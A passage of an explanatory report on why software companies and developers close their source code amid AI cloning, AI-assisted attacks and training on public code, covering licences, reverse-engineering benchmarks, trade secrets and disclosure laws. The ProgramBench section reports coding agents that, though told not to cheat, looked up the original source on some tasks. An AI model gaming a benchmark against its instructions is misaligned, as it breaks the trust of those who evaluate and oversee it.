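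The same discussion gave serious reasons for not moving the tests. Working across two repositories would slow the developers down, and tldraw saw its value as making good decisions about the product, however the code is written. The author didn't mind that tldraw had inspired other products, and suggested that the company itself might one day rebuild tldraw with AI.

tldraw had restricted its licence before any of this. tldraw (2026) explains that since September 2025 the code has been public on GitHub under the company's own licence, and production use requires a licence key. When the company asked six AI models whether tldraw was open source, no two gave the same answer, and ChatGPT said it had an MIT licence. A programmer who believed ChatGPT could put tldraw into a commercial product without realising that it needed a paid licence.

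Convex, which sells a database and server platform for app developers, keeps its testing infrastructure private. Its co-founders Jamie Turner and James Cowling discuss the policy in Convex's July podcast episode *Is Open Source Dying?* (2026). Convex publishes its main server code under the Functional Source License, which the software company Sentry created. The licence allows any use except a competing product or service, and each version becomes open source after two years.

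The case for this arrangement is that customers can still read the code, learn from it and check how it handles their data, while a competitor can't simply host it. But a competitor could ask an AI agent to study the code and write a new program that does the same thing. According to the episode's summary, Turner and Cowling think this is making trade secrets more valuable, and that there may be less open source in future. They also suggest that the team behind a codebase may be worth more than the code.

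It makes sense to withhold tests because an agent can use them to check its work. Convex relies on deterministic simulation testing, which runs a system in an artificial environment where a program controls every delay, crash and lost message. When something fails, the developers can replay the exact sequence of events. This kind of testing matters for databases because rare faults become common at scale. A fault that occurs once in a million operations would occur about every 17 minutes in a database that handles 1,000 operations a second, so a clone might pass every ordinary test and still lose data several times an hour.

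Some software makers kept tests private before AI became a concern, though. The developers of SQLite, a database built into most phones and web browsers, put its code in the public domain but have long sold access to one of its main test suites. And Convex does not appear to have withdrawn any tests that were once public.

Antfly, a small database company, responded to the same worry by making its code open source. It had started with the Elastic License because it feared that a cloud provider would host its database before it had a business of its own, but in October 2026 it moved all its code to Apache 2.0. McDermott argues that a ban on hosting protects a company only if its code is hard to replace. A provider that couldn't host Antfly's code used to need years to write its own, but with coding agents it would need much less time. The licence was therefore protecting Antfly less than the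 company had thought, while users kept asking for open source.

Both positions are reasonable. A ban on hosting forces a competitor to build and test a replacement instead of copying a working product in an afternoon. Cloudflare's clone of Next.js was quick and cheap, but it had security flaws, which businesses tolerate much less in a database than in a new web framework. If agents cut the time to build a trustworthy database from four years to one, the ban would still delay competitors by a year. That delay is worth more to an established vendor with customers to lose than to Antfly, which first needs people to try its product. Antfly also still earns money by hosting its database, which it expects its own team to do best.

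### The developer who named AI training

Daniel Saidi maintains more than 20 open-source projects, including OnboardingKit, a library for introducing new users to an app. On 29 October 2026 he stopped developing the open-source version of OnboardingKit and replaced it with a closed-source version sold by his company, Kankoda. In *Closing Up*, Saidi (2026) says that other projects will follow, each with a free tier and a cheap paid plan.

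He gives two reasons. Fewer people now report problems, suggest changes or give feedback, so he often maintains his projects "in a vacuum". Everything he publishes, including documentation, tests and years of design decisions, also becomes training data for models that help others build the same thing "without me". He accepts that his permissive licence allowed people to use his work, but he feels differently about handing it to a machine.

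Saidi objects to training mainly because it helps people do without him, which connects his complaint to cloning. He doesn't accuse model developers of breaking the attribution condition in the MIT licence, and he would presumably still object if a model named him each time. His decision affects only new work, so model developers can still train on the old code, which remains public under the MIT licence.

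Sentry is the clearest example of a larger company that does complain about missing credit. Whitacre and Zee, who work there, say it is nearly certain that model developers ignore even the minimal attribution conditions of the MIT and BSD licences. But they consider it more serious that AI can easily rewrite a library and that probably nobody owns the copyright in its output. Sentry has not closed its source in response.

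| Organisation | Date | What it withdrew or restricted | Stated reason | AI training named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | Open-source licence; code still public | Resale by cloud providers | No |
| Elastic | January 2021 | Open-source licence, until August 2024; code still public | Resale by Amazon | No |
| Redis | March 2024 | Open-source licence, until May 2025; code still public | Resale by cloud providers | No |
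| Sourcegraph | August 2024 | Main repository | Extra work and risk | No |
| Cockroach Labs | August 2024 | Free use by large companies; code still public | Large companies should pay for the database | No |
| ScyllaDB | December 2024 | Open-source version; code of the paid version became public | Focus on one product | No |
| tldraw | February 2026 | Nothing; the plan to hide its tests was a joke | None | No |
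| Cal.com | April 2026 | Production code; a separate edition is open source | AI-assisted attacks | No |
| NHS England | From April 2026 | About a third of repositories at four NHS-related bodies by November | AI-assisted attacks | No |
| Convex | Policy discussed in July 2026 | Testing infrastructure stays private; server code is public | Protecting a technical advantage | Not in its published summary |
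| Kankoda (Daniel Saidi) | October 2026 | New versions of OnboardingKit | Less engagement from users, and AI training | Yes |
| Antfly | October 2026 | Nothing; moved to an open-source licence | Agents make a hosting ban less useful | No |

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Critics often suspect that a company restricting its code simply wants more money. The database companies' stated reason, that others were reselling their software, was itself about lost revenue. Elastic and Redis later acted in a way that supports this reason, as both offered an open-source licence again once the big cloud providers had their own versions. Cockroach Labs' 2024 decision, by contrast, was about charging its own users.

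Some companies also benefit from the kind of copying they try to prevent. Ayrey and Nolan, who built the Malus rewriting service, claim that MongoDB used an AI agent to recreate copyleft code. If they are right, MongoDB objects to losing its own customers, not to rebuilding other people's software.

Cal.com's motives are harder to judge. Sharma treats the security argument as an excuse, and closing the source did benefit the company commercially. Before, a business could run the full AGPL program on its own servers without paying. Now it has to become a customer or use Cal.diy, which Cal.com presents as a version for hobbyists. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos earlier that month could have caused real alarm or provided a convenient pretext. None of this shows that Pumfleet was insincere, since a company can fear attackers and also welcome extra customers. He says he hopes to return to open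 source as security improves. If Cal.com kept its code closed after AI tools had become good at fixing flaws as well as finding them, the commercial explanation would look stronger.

NHS England had nothing to sell, so its decision shows that fear of AI attackers can be enough to make an organisation hide its code, even against its own rules. OpenSSF's guest article gives a less flattering version of this explanation, in which managers without technical training hear what AI attackers can do but little about how to defend against them, and closing the code "feels decisive".

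But NHS England may also have wanted to move away from open source before Mythos existed. According to Digital Health, it removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, four months before the guidance note. A source told the publication at the time that the reasons were security concerns and a belief that NHS England lacked the capacity to maintain open-source software. Publishing code responsibly takes work, because somebody has to answer questions, remove passwords and fix reported flaws. Sourcegraph gave much the same reason in 2024, without mentioning AI.

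Saidi has little to gain financially. He expects few people to buy a licence and some to be annoyed. He also complains that hardly anyone reports bugs or contributes any more, which could have been enough to make him stop even if no model had trained on his code.

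## Does closing the source protect a company?

Closing the source protects new code better than old code, and software on a company's own servers better than software that customers install. The company cannot recall anything it has already published. Closing the source makes cloning slower and more expensive, though by less than it did a year ago. It can also hinder attackers, but it doesn't fix the flaws they look for. The company may also lose contributors, outside checks and users.

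### Keeping code out of training data

Suppose Lind closes her 2,000-line date library and adds 200 lines before the next release. The old version stays under its licence, copies remain in forks, archives and datasets, and models already trained on it are unaffected. AI companies may have 2,000 of the 2,200 lines in her closed version, or 91%. That share falls as she adds new code or replaces old code.

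Closing the source better protects code written afterward, because software that collects public repositories can't reach it. In a March 2026 update, GitHub said that it does not train on private repository content "at rest", according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). The same update let GitHub train on individual users' Copilot interactions unless they opt out. If a contractor used Copilot on Lind's private code through a personal account without opting out, pieces of that code could still end up in training data.

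Keeping new code out of training data may not achieve what its author wants. Daniel Saidi, who closed OnboardingKit, objected to models that help people build the same thing without him. A model doesn't need his latest version for that, since it has trained on the old one and on many similar libraries. Closing the source makes more sense for a company whose new code contains a method that nobody else has published.

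### Rebuilding a program without its source

Companies that keep their source code private often still give customers the binary, the compiled machine code that a computer runs. Customers can reverse engineer the program, which means working out how it works from the binary or its behaviour, but until recently the labour involved discouraged most people from trying.

Video-game hobbyists have rebuilt source code from executables for years through "matching decompilation". A programmer writes source code for one function, compiles it with the game's original compiler and settings, and revises it until the result matches the original byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents, which can repeat the test for hours without a person checking their work. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable 2009 *Call of Duty* from its executable. But many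 recent successes build on five or six years of volunteers' work, and AI mostly finished the last part.

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools and tracked progress for these projects, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, as saying that AI had broken the community side of the work. Encounter said AI could speed up decompilation significantly with the right guidance and human review, but complained of people who rushed out a "half-baked, barely-functional port" while others did the careful work.

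Clones of commercial office and design software are harder to check, because a new program in another language won't match the original's bytes. Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to write free replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop and Premiere. He promised full parity within a month, then said that 99% parity would take months. Early users reported problems with basic functions, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. Koebler describes various clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs as mostly functional, which is impressive but not enough for a business that relies on them daily.

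The two kinds of copying also carry different legal risks. Code written to compile into exactly the publisher's game is hard to present as independent work. A Photoshop substitute written in new code mainly copies what the program does, which copyright doesn't protect, although Adobe could still object to copied icons, artwork or names.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents could rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. The 200 open-source programs ranged from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The agents could run each program but not inspect its binary, and the team checked the rebuilt versions with 248,853 hidden tests. In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

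The team repeated the experiment with four models that had internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly because they looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the source code was evidently useful to the agents, and closing it prevents them from looking it up.

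A rival can partly make up for the missing source by spending more. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams of agents did better on ProgramBench than single agents, at three to seven times the cost. The extra agents helped most when they explored the program's behaviour before anyone wrote code. On 16 Python libraries where the agents received the file layout and function outlines, extra agents helped most with writing the code. Hiding the source therefore seems mainly to add to the work of finding out how a program behaves. Cheap models can do much of that work. A strong lead agent with cheap planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the added cost.

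A company that closes its source after years of publishing gets less protection than one that never published, because models may recognise the old code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three compression programs. The agent had only the binary and a few supporting files, and had to work out the file format well enough to decode archives and write a working encoder. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on eight builds of each program.

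| Program | Builds solved | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| Existing encoder, mostly public code, with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 minutes |
| Private, on the scale of real software | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 minutes |

Analysing the altered public program cost about a fourteenth as much as analysing the large private one. The comparison covers only one kind of program, and understanding a file format is much easier than rebuilding a whole product. But a database company that closed its source tomorrow would be in a position like the one in the second row until it had rewritten much of its code.

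Software that runs only on the vendor's servers is better protected, because customers never receive the binary. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) lists server-dependent software among the systems that remain much harder to reconstruct. A rival can still use the product, read its documentation and build something similar. O'Nolan expects that competitors will soon be able to rebuild any successful closed product with a public interface in about a week. The Adobe clones partly support that prediction, but they imitate programs that customers install, and they don't yet work well.

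The open-source distributed database rqlite has an MIT licence, so anyone could always copy its code. In *The source code was the moat. But not anymore*, its creator argues that the project's competitive advantage was that it already existed, because someone who wanted one extra feature would add it to rqlite rather than spend years on a new database. After using coding agents on rqlite for three days, he concluded that a new system could now catch up much faster, although distributed databases remain difficult and experience in production still matters.

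This is one developer's judgement rather than a measurement, but if he is right, hiding a database's code protects a company less than it used to, because rivals need the code less. The same agents helped him clear his own backlog, so an established project can also use them to stay ahead.

### Does hiding the code stop attackers?

Cal.com closed its source, arguing that public code lets attackers use AI to search systematically for flaws. The usual reply is that the company can run the same tools and fix the flaws first. Both arguments are partly right.

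Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each AI scan has an 80% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of earlier scans. The company runs one scan and fixes what it finds, leaving about 20 flaws. An attacker who runs the same kind of scan on the public code finds about 16 of them. If hiding the code cuts the attacker's success rate to 20%, the attacker finds about four. If the company instead leaves the code public and runs a second scan, about four flaws remain and the attacker finds about three. In this example, a second scan helps about as much as closing the source, and a company could do both.

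Real scans aren't independent of each other, since some flaws are hard for every tool to find. Cal.com complained that each security product found different flaws, which suggests that repeated scans are useful and that one clean result proves little. An attacker needs only one flaw that the company has missed or hasn't fixed, so a team too small to fix what its scans find has a better case for hiding the code.

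Hiding the source protects a company less if attackers can work from the binary. FOSS Force quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux company CIQ, describing an experiment in which someone else gave an AI model Apple IIe machine code from 1986, printed without its source. The model reconstructed the program's logic and found a subtle bug. But home-computer programs of that era were tiny, and nobody had tried to make this one hard to read.

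Spence and colleagues provide stronger evidence about modern software. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 16,900 lines, and turned them into 262 test binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the binaries that produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Because both models are strong at security work on source code, these results show that the missing source was a real obstacle for them.

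The obstacle was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 82.3% of its gradable binaries at an average cost of $13.50 each. Only 181 of the 262 binaries were gradable, largely because the model often refused the work on security grounds. In a separate internal test, without safeguards or a budget limit, it solved 88% on an average attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Attackers who can't get around the refusals would have to use a weaker model.

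Companies can also protect the binary by encrypting or scrambling the code. On Spence and colleagues' 0-to-6 scale, these protections cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10 points, but each point it scored cost 1.5 times as much.

These tests measure whether an agent understands a program, not whether it can find a security flaw, so they don't show how much safer closed code is. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human on two compact programs. But in a survey of 4,000 real binaries, between 1.9% and 39.1% of each group were too long after decompilation for a model to read at once, even with a million-token context window. Agents can get around this by reading one function at a time and keeping notes, as Popular AI describes, though they may miss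 connections between distant parts of the program.

This evidence about binaries does not apply directly to Cal.com, whose production code runs on its own servers. Attackers can send requests to the service but have no file to decompile, so closing its source may protect Cal.com better than critics of the decision suggest. The protection is weakest where the live service still resembles the code the company published for years.

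Attackers exploit closed software too. Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws came from vendors that don't release their source. This doesn't mean that open and closed software are equally safe, since a fair comparison would need to account for how much people use each and how attractive the targets are.

### Trade secrets

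A company that closes its source can also protect the code as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the company must take reasonable steps to keep the code secret, and the code must have economic value because competitors don't know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. Reasonable steps usually include limited access, confidentiality agreements and rules about which AI tools employees may use.

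Trade secret law protects against theft and breach of confidence. If an engineer takes Lind's private code to a competitor, she can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the competitor from using it, without showing that the competitor's program contains her expression. A trade secret can also cover a method, which copyright does not protect. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, businesses that rely on AI-written code are depending more on trade secrets because their copyright in it is uncertain.

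But Lind can't turn published code back into a secret. The US act also expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that buys her program and has an agent work out how it operates has not stolen anything. If an agent can recover a method in ten minutes for $2, a defendant could also argue that the method was never a trade secret because competitors could readily discover it.

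Companies often respond with a contract that forbids reverse engineering. The effect of such a contract depends on the country, as the dispute between the statistics software company SAS Institute and World Programming shows. World Programming, a British company, studied SAS's software and built a compatible product without seeing the source code. In 2012 the CJEU held that copyright does not protect a program's functions and that a licensed user may study how it works. In the United States, a jury found that World Programming had broken the licence and had obtained the software by fraud, and the damages came to about $79 million. These contracts bind only people who accept them, so they can't stop someone who watches a public demonstration and builds a similar product.

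### What a company gives up

Outside contributors can write a large share of a successful project. When Redis dropped its open-source licence in March 2024, LWN counted who had written the changes since version 7.0, released about two years earlier. Redis employees had written about a fifth, and employees of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, about a quarter. Roughly a third came from people whose employer LWN could not identify. The number of changes is a poor measure of their importance, but several of the main outside developers moved to Valkey, the open-source fork.

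Redis kept its code public, so outsiders could still read it and report problems. A company that closes its source also loses this outside review, and its customers have to trust what it says about how the software handles their data. For an established product, a fork such as Valkey may be the bigger problem, because it starts with the same history and commands and some of the same developers. A small project like OnboardingKit may never be forked.

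Companies now lose less in some ways by closing their source. Google has paused its bug bounties for open source because poor AI-generated reports were overwhelming its reviewers, according to TechSpot. Contributors may also have less reason to improve somebody else's database if, as rqlite's creator argues, they can build their own. But adoption still matters to a new company, as Antfly's move to an open-source licence showed.

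### Selling private code

A company can now sell its private code to AI developers. In June 2026 Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to join a "confidential content offer pilot" that would pay them for their code, including archived projects. SmarterArticles, citing 404 Media, reports that the invitation didn't mention AI, though a linked page described partnerships to improve Google's AI products. The deal was non-exclusive, and the developers would keep their rights. Google has not made the prices public.

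In August Google won an auction for the corporate data of Spirit Airlines with a bid of $10 million. The airline had stopped flying in May. A later court filing listed about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Microsoft Teams items and 30 million lines of code. Even if the entire price had been for the code, Google would have paid only about 33 cents a line.

Smaller companies have sold their code too. Keelan Miskell received roughly $25,000 for the codebase of a crypto start-up he was closing. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, opened a marketplace for such assets in April 2026 and had arranged more than 150 deals by October. Sellers typically received between $10,000 and $100,000. The training company Turing also buys complete repositories from defunct start-ups.

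Buyers want the history as well as the finished code. Abandoned attempts, reviewers' objections and bug reports show how people solve a problem, and AI developers can turn them into practice tasks for agents. Private code is also useful for testing, because models are unlikely to have trained on it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on codebases that the company licensed from other companies. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks.

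These prices are too low to persuade a healthy database company to close its source. They matter more to a failing start-up, which might otherwise get nothing for its code. A company that had developed in public would also have less to sell, because its code, discussions and history would already be available for free.

Most private repositories contain open-source components. A company that sells a copy of its code distributes those components to the buyer, so it has to meet their licence conditions.

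The sale can also put the seller's trade secrets at risk. A confidentiality agreement may preserve them while the code stays with the buyer, but a model trained on the code might memorise a distinctive passage and later reproduce it for a competitor who never signed the agreement.

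## What credit or payment are authors owed, and what rules have been proposed?

A start-up can sell its private code to an AI developer, but someone who publishes code in a public repository can't, because anyone may already copy it for free. Many of these authors still think AI developers owe them credit, a say in whether models train on their code, or money. The law gives them little of this. The EU and California make developers publish summaries of their training data, and the EU lets authors opt out of text and data mining. No law in the EU, Britain or the United States makes AI developers pay these authors. Whether they deserve more depends partly on what they gave away when they published.

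### What authors gave away

Some authors regard credit as what they are owed for sharing code under a permissive license. It can be worth a lot to Lind, because employers notice it, users know where to report bugs, and other programmers offer help. On this view, an AI developer that strips her name from its training data hasn't given her what she is owed. But Lind asked for credit only for copies, so her claim is strong when a tool outputs her 40 lines and weak otherwise. A programmer who reads her function, learns how to handle two-digit years and writes a different one has never owed her credit, and most of what a model writes is closer to that than to a copy. Crediting everyone whose code influenced a suggestion would also produce a list of millions of names that nobody would read.

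Copyleft authors ask for more, because they shared their code on the understanding that others would share in return. An AI company that trains on GPL code and sells access to a closed model benefits from their sharing without sharing in return. But the GPL never required everyone who benefits to give something back. Web companies have run modified GPL programs on private servers for decades without having to publish their changes. The GNU project, for which the GPL was originally written, began as a free replacement for Unix, a proprietary operating system. If programmers could study how Unix worked and write GNU, it is hard to object in principle when somebody learns from GNU and writes something else. Supporters of copyleft can answer that GNU gave users more freedom than Unix had, while a closed model gives them less. That is a good reason to prefer developers who publish their weights,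 but it doesn't show that companies with closed models broke a promise.

Whether authors consented to AI training depends partly on when they published. Lind published her function in 2016, years before anyone sold a model that writes code, so she can't have had training in mind. Defenders of training reply that open-source licences are broad on purpose, and that an author who chooses one accepts use by banks, armies and competitors, including uses nobody has thought of yet. This is a fair answer to anyone who has published since Copilot appeared in 2021, because they could have known that AI developers would train on their code. It is less convincing for older projects, whose authors may have died or lost interest and can't opt out now.

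AI developers also argue that learning isn't copying, since students have always learned from public code and nobody thinks they owe royalties. But students rarely memorise whole functions and repeat them, as some models do. A student also becomes one more programmer, who might fix a bug in Lind's library, while an AI company sells what its model learned to millions of people who may never visit her project. Copyright already covers the memorised functions, but it doesn't cover the lost visitors, because a model can draw them away without copying any code.

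Another argument against restrictions is that if authors closed their repositories, students, researchers and hobbyists would lose access, while the largest AI companies would still have the old code and could afford to buy private code. This is a good reason for an individual author to hesitate before closing the source, but a poor reason to accept whatever AI companies do, since it makes unpaid volunteers responsible for protecting the public. The argument also doesn't count against a rule that applies only to large commercial developers.

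### Tailwind and the lost visitors

Tailwind CSS is a free, MIT-licensed framework for styling web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, sold templates and page components, which people discovered while reading the documentation. In January 2026 its chief executive, Adam Wathan, said revenue was down close to 80% although the framework was more popular than ever. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, he laid off three of his four engineers and blamed AI assistants.

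If revenue had fallen in proportion to visits, it would have dropped by 40%. A fall of 80% over the same period would mean that each visit brought in about a third as much as before. AI may explain much of this too, since someone who can ask a model for a page design has less reason to buy a template. But Tailwind sold lifetime access for a single payment, so it always needed new customers, and it competed with free collections of components. We can't tell from one company's figures how much each of these causes contributed.

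An agent that builds a page with Tailwind normally installs the framework with its copyright notice intact, as the licence requires. A stricter rule on credit or consent would therefore not have saved the jobs lost at Tailwind.

Tailwind Labs later joined Shopify, the e-commerce company, which uses the framework heavily. Wathan writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the framework is installed over 110 million times a week and that the same team will keep maintaining it under the MIT licence. The company no longer sells its paid products to new customers. Users have lost little, but the project now depends on one large company instead of many small buyers.

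Economists have reached a similar conclusion in theory. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by Koren, Békés and colleagues, models a market in which AI agents choose and assemble open-source components for people who never read the documentation or report a bug. Software becomes cheaper to write, but maintainers who earn money only through contact with users lose their income and publish less. If this effect is large enough, everyone ends up worse off despite the higher productivity. The result depends on the assumption about income, which fits Tailwind well but not the Linux kernel, where large companies pay many of the developers.

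Researchers have measured the lost contact better than the lost money. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that people ask each other less when they can ask a model, but it doesn't show how much maintainers lose.

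### What scraping costs

AI companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, can also overload small servers. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working week dealing with aggressive crawlers.

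Some projects now make each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page. This takes little computing for one reader but a lot for a crawler that requests millions of pages. It can also block archives that preserve public code and people with old devices. The strain from crawling is easier to remedy than the other harms, since an AI company could download a shared dataset once instead of fetching the same pages repeatedly. The projects' complaint is about inconsiderate behaviour and bandwidth use, so it would be just as valid if every crawler were fully licensed.

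### Rules that would make developers disclose their training data

An author who wants credit or payment first has to know that a developer used their code. Most of the new rules therefore concern disclosure. The table lists the main measures and what each would do for Lind.

| Concern | Measure | What Lind would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, training-data summary | The main sources, probably including GitHub, but not her repository | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
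| Disclosure | California AB 2013 | Broad categories of data | In force; xAI is challenging it in court |
| Disclosure | California AB 412 | An answer about her own code, if she had registered it | Failed; held in committee in August 2026 |
| Consent | EU opt-out from text and data mining | A chance to make her licence apply again | In force |
| Consent | UK exception with an opt-out | The same, if developers respected it | No longer the government's preference since March 2026 |
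| Payment | Indian compulsory licence | Possibly a share of royalties | Proposed in December 2025 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the largest public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. A newspaper might find its own domain on the list, but GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of repositories under one domain, so Lind would learn only that the model had trained on some of them. The name of a public dataset would help her more, because she could search the dataset for her function.

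The Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs. Its preamble extends this to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose copyright chapter commits them to follow robots.txt, reduce the risk of infringing output and accept complaints from authors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

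California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that developers must disclose, including where their datasets came from, when they collected them, and whether they bought or licensed them. The law has no exemption for small companies or for models with public weights. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

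According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law, developers must say whether their datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent. For a coding model the answer is almost always yes, so this disclosure does not help Lind. Developers must also say whether they cleaned the data and why, which could be more useful because a developer that deleted copyright notices might have to mention it. This could help authors with the question the Ninth Circuit left open in the Copilot case, whether deleting notices before training is unlawful. However, the law requires only a high-level summary, and a developer might write only that it removed repetitive text. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and information from users.

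xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could help rivals. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports his finding, on 4 March, that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI's worry is plausible for an unusual source, but hardly for GitHub, which any company building a coding model would think of. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

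The Knight Institute, which litigates for free expression, supports the state despite the free-speech argument against the law. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

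### Why AB 412 failed to satisfy its critics

AB 412 would have let Lind ask an AI developer whether its training data included her code. Under the bill's June 2026 text (California Legislature, *Generative artificial intelligence*, 2025), the owner of a registered work could send a developer the work's registration number. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data for "exact or substantially similar copies" and send back a list of what it found. The search had to allow for minor changes, so it would need fingerprinting methods like Winnowing. It could therefore have found copies of Lind's function in other people's projects.

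Each day of delay after the 30 days would count as a separate violation, for which the developer would owe $1,000 or the owner's actual loss, whichever was greater. But the owner would have to give 30 days' notice before suing, and a developer that answered within that time would owe nothing. In practice, the developer would have about 60 days to answer, and a single request still ignored at that point would cost it around $30,000.

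EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that backed GitHub in the Copilot appeal, wrote on 1 June that the bill "Demands the Impossible". It mainly objected that developers would have to keep a list of the copyrighted works in their data, although nobody can search the Copyright Office's records in bulk to check which works are registered. A forum or photo site may hold millions of items with no reliable information about who owns them. EFF also warned that the bill's definition of a developer reached far beyond the large AI companies.

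The bill's later text deals with much of this. Owners had to provide their own registration numbers, so developers didn't need to search the register. The bill covered only commercial uses of a model, and it exempted models trained entirely on datasets that anyone can download for free. That exemption would have favoured open projects such as BigCode over companies that keep their data secret.

EFF's objection still applies to code, though to a lesser extent. A registration number identifies a program's title and owner but doesn't provide its code, and the Copyright Office usually keeps only the first and last 25 pages of a long program. The bill said that owners did not have to supply a copy in a form suitable for training. Lind could point to her public repository, but an owner of closed software might refuse to supply anything the developer could search for, and the developer would then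 have to guess what to look for.

EFF also argued that federal copyright law might override the bill, and that owners can already sue, as more than 100 US lawsuits against AI companies show. Those suits are weak evidence that open-source authors can do the same, since they mostly lack the money to sue on a suspicion. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, described it as a right to know. In testimony published by CalMatters, she said that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained", and the bill's text supports that claim.

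The bill stalled in a Senate committee on 13 August 2026 and expired with the legislative session. It would have helped few open-source authors, because most never register their code. A law that let authors identify their work by its repository address would suit them better.

### Opt-in, opt-out and the British debate

Britain debated for more than a year whether to adopt an opt-out like the EU's or an opt-in rule, under which a developer needs permission first. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its consultation offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining broadly, or allow it with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government initially preferred the opt-out.

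Most respondents rejected the opt-out. *AI and copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that 88% of those who used the online survey wanted licences in all cases and only 3% wanted the opt-out. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and many repeated template letters, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the opt-out, because other countries are more permissive.

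The strictest option, requiring licences in all cases, would have given open-source authors who use permissive licences credit but no money, without their having to do anything. A novelist's book comes with no general permission to copy, so a developer would have had to negotiate and probably pay. Lind has already granted a licence, so a developer could have used her function without contacting her, as long as it kept her notice as the MIT licence requires. GPL authors would have gained less, since their licence lets people make private copies unconditionally.

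A British rule would also have applied to few of the relevant companies. In its report, the government expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive laws. The EU has tried to address this problem by attaching copyright duties to the sale of a model, wherever its developer trained it.

The UK government published its report on 18 March 2026, at the end of a nine-month deadline set by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). It dropped its preference for the opt-out, proposed no replacement, and promised to gather more evidence. In a statement published by UK Parliament, a minister also promised a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data.

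Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* then asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to respond. On 27 August the government replied that it was considering such a duty, but would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, asked in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), when the review would appear and which minister was now in charge.

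### Levies, funds and licensing deals

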